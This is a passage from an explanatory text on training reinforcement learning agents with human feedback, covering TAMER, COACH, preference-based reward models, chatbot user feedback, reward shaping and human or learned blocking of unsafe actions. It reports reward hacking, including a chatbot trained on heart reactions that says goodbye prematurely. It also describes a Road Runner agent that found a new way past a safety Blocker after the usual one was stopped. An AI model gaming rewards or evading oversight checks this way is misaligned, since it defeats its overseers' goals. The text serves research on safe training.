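The advantage of going right shrinks towards zero as the robot learns to go right, so a trainer who gives feedback of this kind will gradually stop praising that move. An action's advantage can also change sign, as the feedback on the dog did. Suppose the robot can stay where it is, as in the earlier example. For a robot that almost always goes left, staying is worth 0.9 × −10 = −9, which is 1 better than its average. For one that almost always goes right, staying is worth 7.29, which is 0.81 worse than its average.

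The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this reading is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no table of predicted approval. It uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, and α is the learning rate. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the other way. With a standard logistic policy and α = 1, a robot that goes right half the time will do so 62% of the time after one "good" for going right, and 71% after a second.

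Neither method updates the agent when the person gives no feedback, but the reasons differ. TAMER skips the update because the person may have stopped paying attention or left. If it counted silence as a score of 0, one silent step in the corridor could erase an earlier "good". COACH multiplies its update by the feedback f, which is 0 when the person is silent. This is better justified, because an action that the agent has fully learned has an advantage close to zero. With either method, the agent can't tell whether a silent trainer is satisfied or has looked away.

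Praising a TAMER agent less often or less strongly than before, without stopping entirely, can harm what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, which lowered the predicted approval for staying below that for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

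The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills. One of the researchers did all the training and knew how to exploit COACH's strengths, so the comparison doesn't show how well a novice would do.

To handle delayed feedback, COACH applies each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of previous actions, so one press can affect a longer sequence. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, reports success with a delay of just over one second. The right setting depends on the trainer and the task.

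The proof that COACH converges requires feedback to match the current policy's action values or advantages, which a trainer can only estimate by watching. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can behave sub-optimally even under advantage feedback. It also proves that a modified, episodic version converges under this and two other kinds of feedback.

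### Fitting a reward to comparisons

TAMER and COACH learn from a person who watches the agent live. This is practical for a robot that learns a behaviour in two minutes, but an agent can need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts a person's judgements. The agent learns from these predictions, so the person has to judge only a small sample of its behaviour.

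In the method used by Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. The system picks pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asks a person which is better. It also trains the reward model to fit all the answers so far. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

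The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If two options have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance that the person prefers the higher-reward option is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible.

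In the corridor, falling into the hole and reaching the goal differ by 20. The formula implies that a person comparing the two would choose the hole about once in 500 million comparisons, but real people make mistakes far more often. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every predicted preference at 95%.

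The person's answers depend only on differences in reward, so the robot can't tell from them whether every step's reward is too high by the same amount. Adding 2 to every step in the corridor changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But in cell 3 it makes entering the goal worth 12 and pacing for ever worth 20, so the robot is back in a positive circuit. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because an ending can reveal whether the agent did well. When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to each step doesn't change which policy is best.

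With 700 comparisons from a person, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons. The agent improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the experiments needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

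The person had to keep giving feedback as the agent trained. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only early in training, the reward model captured part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what the model missed. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

The corridor can produce the same failure. Early clips might lead the reward model to give 1 for each move right and 0 for each move left, which would make the robot pace between cells 2 and 3. If the person keeps comparing new clips and always prefers those that end in the goal, the predicted reward for entering the goal will rise. Once that reward passes 4.74, the robot will enter the goal, provided the other rewards haven't changed.

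### Ratings and replies from the users of chatbots

Language model developers use the same formula, but the person compares two responses to the same message instead of two video clips. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger this way. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and reward models fitted to their choices supplied most of the reward.

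Annotators often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Training a reward model on these judgements hardly changed its accuracy in predicting a single annotator's choice, which stayed at 59% to 60%, but on pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. The reward model had improved, but disagreement between annotators hid this in the first test. Conflicting labels were still useful for training, since models trained on them did about as well as those trained only on unanimous labels.

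Users of a deployed product give feedback on a much larger scale, but they don't react to most responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart, known as a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a content user who pressed nothing counted the same as an annoyed one. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a heart.

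Across ten versions of the chatbot, however, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on this reward, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each on at least a million user messages.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
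|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

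A chatbot's users can also react late, by several turns rather than a fraction of a second. Nie and colleagues found that people often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore scores long answers higher than useful questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. Nie and colleagues used such ratings only to help select example responses for training, not as the reward for reinforcement learning.

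Users say more in their replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify messages from over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. In another 40%, the user moved on to a new request, which could mean that the last answer was good or that the user had given up.

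Jin and colleagues turned the corrections into comparisons. They showed a model its original response and the user's reply, and asked it to rewrite the response. The rewrite and the original formed a pair, with the rewrite preferred unless a reward model scored it lower. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model in the training loop. In a test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in a solution but didn't correct it. Training on the resulting pairs raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

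A user's reply can also show which part of a response was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that checks how likely the model would have been to write each word, or piece of a word, if it had already seen the reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The paragraph's words become less likely in hindsight, so they receive a negative advantage, and training makes the model less likely to write them. As in COACH, the signal is relative to the current policy's behavior, but here the model calculates it from the user's words.

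Users' replies are still an unreliable source of reward. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model learns more from the content of users' feedback than from only whether it was positive or negative. The content helped on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer and more complex ones.

### Pushing a reward model too far

The repeated goodbyes are an example of over-optimisation. An agent that trains hard enough against an imperfect reward model finds responses that the model scores too highly. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the quality that people care about stops improving or declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem, describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

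Nie and colleagues saw this problem in the twelfth version of their chat model. On conversations from users, the reward model preferred the new version's responses 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement per active user dropped by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, and later versions increased engagement again. The threshold is based on eight public releases of one product, so other developers would have to find their own.

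Measuring over-optimisation precisely requires a true reward to compare with the predicted one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a simulated human. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each new prompt, a small model chose the response it rated highest from up to 8,192, and the large model's score for that response served as the true reward. A larger pool is a harder test of the small model because it is more likely to contain a response that the model badly overrates.

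Earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had shown that the true reward first rises with the square root of this pressure and later falls. Aouad and colleagues derived how the number of comparisons limits the gain:

achievable gain ∝ √min(K, log M)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the pressure, measured as the distance between the new policy's probabilities and the original policy's. The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, more pressure doesn't help and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only about 2.3, so they support only that much more pressure.

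The measured peaks grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the simulated human's answers differ from its true preference.

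These experiments had one judge with fixed opinions and selected from existing responses instead of training a new policy. In a deployed product, the responses people judge change with every release. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons of recorded conversations, but on only 56–58% of those from October to December. For comparisons made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, about the same as guessing. Adding the newer comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on December's recorded conversations to 74%, so annotators have to keep working for as long as the chat model keeps changing.

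## What goes wrong when human approval is added to an existing reward, and what prevents it?

Many tasks already have an environment reward, such as a game score, that defines success but comes too rarely for the agent to learn quickly. A person can add approval to it, so that the agent maximises the sum:

total reward = environment reward + human reward

Adding human approval to an existing reward is a form of reward shaping. In the original corridor, the robot learned only about cell 3 from its first successful walk. If a person adds a bonus of 2 for every move right, the entry for moving right from any cell becomes positive the first time the robot tries that move there.

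*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used shaping on Bowling and Skiing, two Atari games where learning algorithms had done badly. An operator reviewed recorded play and marked actions and states as good or bad, and a set of neural networks learned to predict the marks. The agent received an extra reward of 1 for taking the action the networks predicted was best, if the networks agreed closely enough, and a similar bonus based on the marks for states. The agent scored 21.4% more than a human expert in Bowling and matched one in Skiing. But with these bonuses, the agent was not guaranteed to keep pursuing the original score.

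### When a bonus becomes too large

With a bonus b for each move right, a robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal has a return of

b + 0.9b + 0.81(b + 10) = 8.1 + 2.71b

A robot that goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3, as before, never collects the reward of 10 and has a return of about 5.74b.

| Bonus for each move right | Return from finishing | Return from going back and forth |
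|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.52 | 11.47 |
| 3 | 16.23 | 17.21 |

With a bonus of 2 the robot still finishes. With a bonus of 3 it never does, although the person rewarded only correct moves.

The threshold comes from the choice in cell 3. Entering the goal earns 10 + b and ends the episode. Turning back earns 0, then b, then 0, then b, and so on, which is worth 0.9b / (1 − 0.9²), or 4.737b. The two are equal when 10 = 3.737b, so the largest safe bonus is about 2.68. The same calculation for other discounts gives very different limits:

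| Discount | Bonus above which the robot never finishes |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 26.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 |

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

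### How often people create these loops

These loops are the "positive circuits" that Knox and Stone identified in training by human reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they measured how readily people produce such circuits. They first looked at records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one had given more reward than punishment, and the exception had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave mostly positive feedback.

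The researchers then trained new agents on reward models fitted to the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, using different discounts. At a discount of 1, the agents failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit under all 19 models, which is the worst possible result. At 0.99, they failed under 18 of them. The agents were still learning, since under every model they earned more total reward per episode at a discount of 1 than at 0.

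Those trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate approval, so their feedback might have suited that kind of agent. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained a robot in a 30-cell maze while it used the discount being tested. Success fell steadily as the discount rose, and the difference between discounts of 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created one.

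Human reward was the only reward in these experiments. An environment reward for reaching the goal can outweigh the reward from a small loop, as it does in the corridor with a bonus of 2. It can't at a discount factor of 1, because a loop that earns any positive reward eventually earns more than any fixed reward.

A low discount factor is a less attractive remedy here than when the person supplied all the reward, because it also reduces how much the environment's reward at the goal is worth from earlier cells. With a discount factor of 0.5, the goal is worth 2.5 from cell 1 instead of 8.1, and with a factor of 0 it is worth nothing.

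### Rewarding progress and charging for its loss

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem at any discount. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged. To see why, write out the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

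[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential. If the path ends in a state with potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the path never ends, the last term shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. (At γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode.)

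Shaping therefore lowers the return of every path from a given state by the same amount:

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

Suppose the person in the corridor gives cells 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 3, 6 and 9, and both end cells a potential of 0.

| Move | Environment reward | Shaping reward | Total |
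|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 to goal | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| 1 to hole | −10 | −3 | −13 |

Walking straight to the goal now returns 2.4 + 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.1, which is the original 8.1 minus the starting potential of 3. Going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 returns −3, which is the original 0 minus 3. The robot still gets a positive reward for each step towards the goal, but it loses more than that whenever it steps back.

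The penalty of 9 at the goal is part of the cancellation, even though it seems to discourage reaching the goal. If an end cell had a positive potential, the last term would remain and act as an extra reward for finishing there. If a person mistakenly gave the hole a potential of 21, the robot would go into it, because 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 exceeds the difference of 18.1 between the two moves in cell 1.

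Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is safe without further knowledge of the task. The flat bonus of 2 is harmless in this corridor at a discount of 0.9, but confirming that requires knowing the size of the prize and the discount.

The theorem covers what the agent finally learns, and the choice of potential determines how quickly it learns it. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three middle cells. Every move right then has a total reward of 0, and moving left from these cells has a total reward of −18.1, −1.71 and −1.9 respectively. These totals are the moves' advantages under the optimal policy, so a robot whose table starts at zero needs only one wrong attempt in each cell to learn to move right.

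Only someone who already had the solution could supply those values exactly, but a rough estimate can be easy to make. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number. When the agent had to collect flags in order on the way, they multiplied an estimate for the whole journey by the share of flags still to collect.

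### Advice about actions, and advice that changes

People often want to say "go right here" and not "cell 3 is promising". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. The potentials cancel as before, but they now leave Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add it back when it chooses an action.

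Suppose the person gives every move right a potential of 3 and every move left a potential of 0. In cell 3, the shaped value of right is 10 − 3 = 7, while left keeps its value of 8.1. A robot that chose the move with the higher shaped value would turn back from the goal. Adding each move's potential back to its shaped value restores the original values of 10 for right and 8.1 for left.

This correction means the advice can't be fully independent of the agent's design. A protocol program like those Abel and colleagues describe can add any of these shaping rewards without access to the agent's workings. But it can't make the agent add the potential back, so somebody has to change the agent's rule for choosing actions.

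A person may also revise their advice as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that potentials can change during learning, as long as the calculation uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

If the person rates cell 2 at 6 when the robot arrives, the program has to subtract 6 when the robot leaves, even if the person has since changed the rating to 4. The two terms then cancel each other, regardless of what the person does later. Wiewiora's result that a fixed potential has the same effect as different starting Q-values (Wiewiora, 2003) does not hold for potentials that change.

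Devlin and Kudenko tested this with deliberately useless advice. In a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps, they drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a cell. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Although the potentials never converged, the agent learned the 41-step route in both cases. It took longer than an agent without shaping, so the guarantee covers the final policy but not how long the agent takes to learn it.

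The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. A task can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. In a two-agent coordination game, pairs trained without shaping learned the best combination less than 10% of the time. Pairs with random shaping learned it more often because the extra rewards changed what they tried.

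### Advice that doesn't fit a potential

No potential over the corridor's cells reproduces the flat bonus of 3 for moving right. Cell 3 needs a potential of −3 to give a bonus of 3 for entering the goal, and cells 2 and 1 need potentials of −5.7 and −8.13 to give the same bonus for the other moves right. These potentials also fix the reward for every move left. Moving left from cell 3 must carry a penalty of 2.13, and falling into the hole must earn a bonus of 8.13. No trainer would praise the fall, though the robot would still avoid the hole because the bonus is smaller than the loss of 10.

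Designers want more from a reward than safety. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) judges rewards by whether they preserve the optimal policy, whether people can interpret them, and whether they speed up learning. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of humanoid running, most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

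Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) was an attempt to keep the guarantee for any kind of advice. The person supplies an ordinary reward function, and the agent gradually learns a potential whose changes reproduce that function. DPBA's designers believed that if the potential started at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back when choosing actions.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The shaped values are too low by the current potential, not the initial one, so the missing correction grows as the potential develops. They tested DPBA on a four-cell grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never learned the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but then good advice slowed learning. The correction works against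 the advised actions because their potential has usually become more negative since the agent received the earlier shaping rewards.

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward altogether. The agent learns its Q-values from the environment reward alone. In a separate table, H, it estimates how much advice reward each action will bring in the long run. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

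Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The agent then ignores the advice and acts only on what it has learned about the task.

In the corridor, a robot following PIES with the bonus of 3 can still go back and forth at first. Once its estimates are accurate, it starts entering the goal when 3ξ drops below the threshold of 2.68, which happens when ξ is below about 0.89. With C = 50, ξ reaches that level after six episodes. But an episode of going back and forth never ends by itself, so the designer has to impose a step limit or the advice will never fade. Behboudian and colleagues set limits of 100 steps on the four-cell grid and 10,000 on a larger one.

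PIES found the best route on the four-cell grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, but only slightly faster on the four-cell grid. The researchers chose how quickly to fade the advice by trying several settings and keeping the best, which on the four-cell grid meant fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good a person's advice is can't set C this way in advance, and fading bad advice too slowly prolongs the harm. All the advice came from fixed formulas, so the experiments don't test how PIES performs with a trainer who is late, inconsistent or bored.

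## What changes when a person vetoes or recommends the agent's actions?

PIES does not change the reward and lets advice influence only which action the agent picks. A person can also influence that choice directly by vetoing or recommending an action. A veto can protect the agent from its first step onward, but a person with imperfect knowledge may also veto the best action.

### Blocking with imperfect knowledge

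Abel and colleagues give a rule that avoids this mistake. Suppose the person's estimate of every action value, Q_H(s, a), is within β of the optimal value Q∗(s, a). The person blocks an action only if it looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking action. The agent may therefore take any action for which

Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, ·) − 2β

The optimal action always passes this test. At worst, the person underrates it by β and overrates another action by β. Since the other action's true value is no higher, that action can appear at most 2β better.

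The rule also limits how bad an allowed action can be. The person's estimate for an allowed action is at most 2β below their highest estimate, so it is also at most 2β below their estimate for the optimal action. The person may have overrated the allowed action by up to β and underrated the optimal one by up to β, so the true gap between them is at most 4β.

In the original corridor, going left from cell 1 is worth 18.1 less than going right. A person whose estimates are within 4.5 of the true values will always block it, since 4β is then 18. So a person needs only very rough knowledge to prevent the fall. Going left from cells 2 and 3 is only 1.71 and 1.9 worse than going right, so even a person with errors of up to 0.5 may allow those moves.

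Abel and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the return of the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below optimal. Their proof covers only a single action followed by optimal play, and the corridor is a counterexample to the stronger claim. With β = 0.5, the person may rate the moves in cell 3 at 9.5 for right and 8.6 for left, and so allow both. A robot that always turns back in cell 3 and returns from cell 2 never reaches the goal. Each turn back lowers the return by 1.9, which is within the limit of 4β = 2. But the robot turns back every second step, so the total discounted loss is 1.9 / (1 − 0.9²) = 10, the full optimal value of cell 3.

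If the agent loses up to 4β at every step, the total loss can reach

4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β / (1 − γ)

This is 20 in the example and would be 200 at a discount of 0.99. The rule never removes the better move, so the robot can still learn to stop turning back, but the rule doesn't guarantee a good return in the meantime.

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with an added large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. One agent could break the speed limit and learn from the penalty. A program blocked every action by the other agent that would have broken the limit. Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions, the agent without blocking was performing nearly as well as the other by the end, but its total return for the whole period was about five times worse.

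In the second experiment, blocking made learning faster. The agent drove a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid, and a program blocked every attempt to drop the passenger in the wrong place and gave a penalty of 0.01. This kept the agent from exploring many useless situations. With blocking, Q-learning earned substantially more reward, and R-MAX, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of the environment, solved the task within a few episodes. The programs that stood in for the person knew exactly what to block, so neither experiment tests the rule for imperfect knowledge.

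### Training a program to take over the blocking

In a small task, a program can store every blocked move in a table, and the person can stop supervising once the agent has tried each dangerous move once. A video game has too many possible screens for such a table, so Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate a person's vetoes.

Two of the researchers did the blocking in this study. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and stopped catastrophic actions, and the agent received a penalty for each one. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment without being good at the game.

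| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Send "up" instead | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | Send the same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Make the agent choose again | Deaths per frame down from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

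Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The failures in Road Runner occurred because dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of level 1, where the agent earned more points than on level 2. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

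Agents that were penalized but not blocked caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game under the Blocker's protection, it still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 100 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze its learning and made it always take its most probable action. An agent that keeps learning can therefore forget to avoid catastrophes, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

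Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour needed to train a Blocker as

human time = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because a new agent blunders constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the researchers projected at least a year of watching.

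A person's vetoes can also make the remaining examples harder to collect. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to penalties for shooting the left barrier by staying to the left of it, where it never had a chance to shoot the others. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples this way would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

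Blocking an action at the last moment doesn't help when the agent has too much momentum to stop, so *Look Before You Leap* has the Blocker look ahead. Before each action, the system uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several steps of the agent's current policy. If the Blocker predicts a catastrophe in any of these steps, a planning program chooses a different action. The paper compares this approach with an adapted version of the method from Saunders and colleagues on five simulated control tasks. The older method worked well only in the task where a sliding puck could stop at once. The new method also prevented most catastrophes in the other tasks, and nearly all of them when the puck needed several steps to brake.

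The new system still needed human labels, and its designers limited the labeling work by starting some episodes near obstacles. They also hid the collision penalty from the agent during this phase, so that it would keep making the mistakes the Blocker had to learn from.

*UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training robots, gives the learned program a larger role. A second agent learns when to intervene, which corrective action to take and when to hand back control. It learns while the robot's own policy is still training, and a person can still take over for safety.

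### Which action goes in the record

When a person replaces an action, what the agent learns depends on whether the program stores the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose a person always changes left to right in cell 1 of the corridor, and the robot already has correct values for the other cells. Its values for cell 1 start at zero, and η = 1.

| What the program stores after a replaced left | Value of left | Value of right | Choice once the person has gone |
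|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, left | 8.1 | 8.1 | Either |
| The executed action, right | 0 | 8.1 | Right |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 5 | 3.1 | 8.1 | Right |

With the first kind of record, the robot can't tell the two moves apart. If it breaks ties at random, then after the person leaves, it will fall into the hole half the time. Its average return from cell 1 then drops from 8.1 to −0.95.

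If the robot stores the executed action, it learns the correct value of "right" but nothing about "left", which stays at its starting value. Zero is low enough here that the robot still prefers "right". But designers sometimes start the table with high values to encourage exploration. With a starting value of 20, the robot would propose "left" every time, the person would correct it every time, and it would fall as soon as nobody was watching.

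Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning with this kind of record converges to the true values, as if nobody had intervened. But their proof, like the standard one for Q-learning, requires that every action be tried infinitely often, which can't happen if a person always blocks the move left in cell 1. The choice of record also affects whether an agent learns to avoid being overridden.

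A penalty gives the robot a reason to stop proposing left, even though it never sees the hole. Any positive penalty breaks the tie, but matching the true value of −10 would take a penalty of 18.1. However, a penalty also teaches the robot the person's mistakes. If the person once replaces right with left in cell 3, the entry for right falls from 10 to 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. The robot will then prefer to turn back until an exploratory step right restores the correct value.

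*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these records on a simulated quadrotor, along with a fourth option that stores both the penalised proposal and the executed action. A program with a model of the aircraft replaced unsafe actions. On average across five learning algorithms with ten runs each, storing the proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions. It also did better than training without a safety program.

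Storing the executed action lowered performance when the program replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, most clearly with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing only the executed action with off-policy methods. They warn that a penalty could fail in other tasks if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) similarly advises that an on-policy learner has to store its own proposal, while an off-policy learner can store either action.

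An agent that trains with such a program may come to depend on it and do badly alone, but this matters only if the protection ends. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under a permanent safety filter, an agent that knows nothing about the filter can eventually do as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. In the corridor, the tie at 8.1 is harmless as long as something turns every left into a right.

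The form of a veto also affects how much a person has to judge. A person who replaces unsafe actions needs to assess only the agent's proposal and know one safe alternative. Masking removes all unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so somebody has to assess every action in each state the agent reaches. Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to implement when there is a short list of actions, but they know of no efficient method that works in general for continuous movements.

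### Recommendations as evidence

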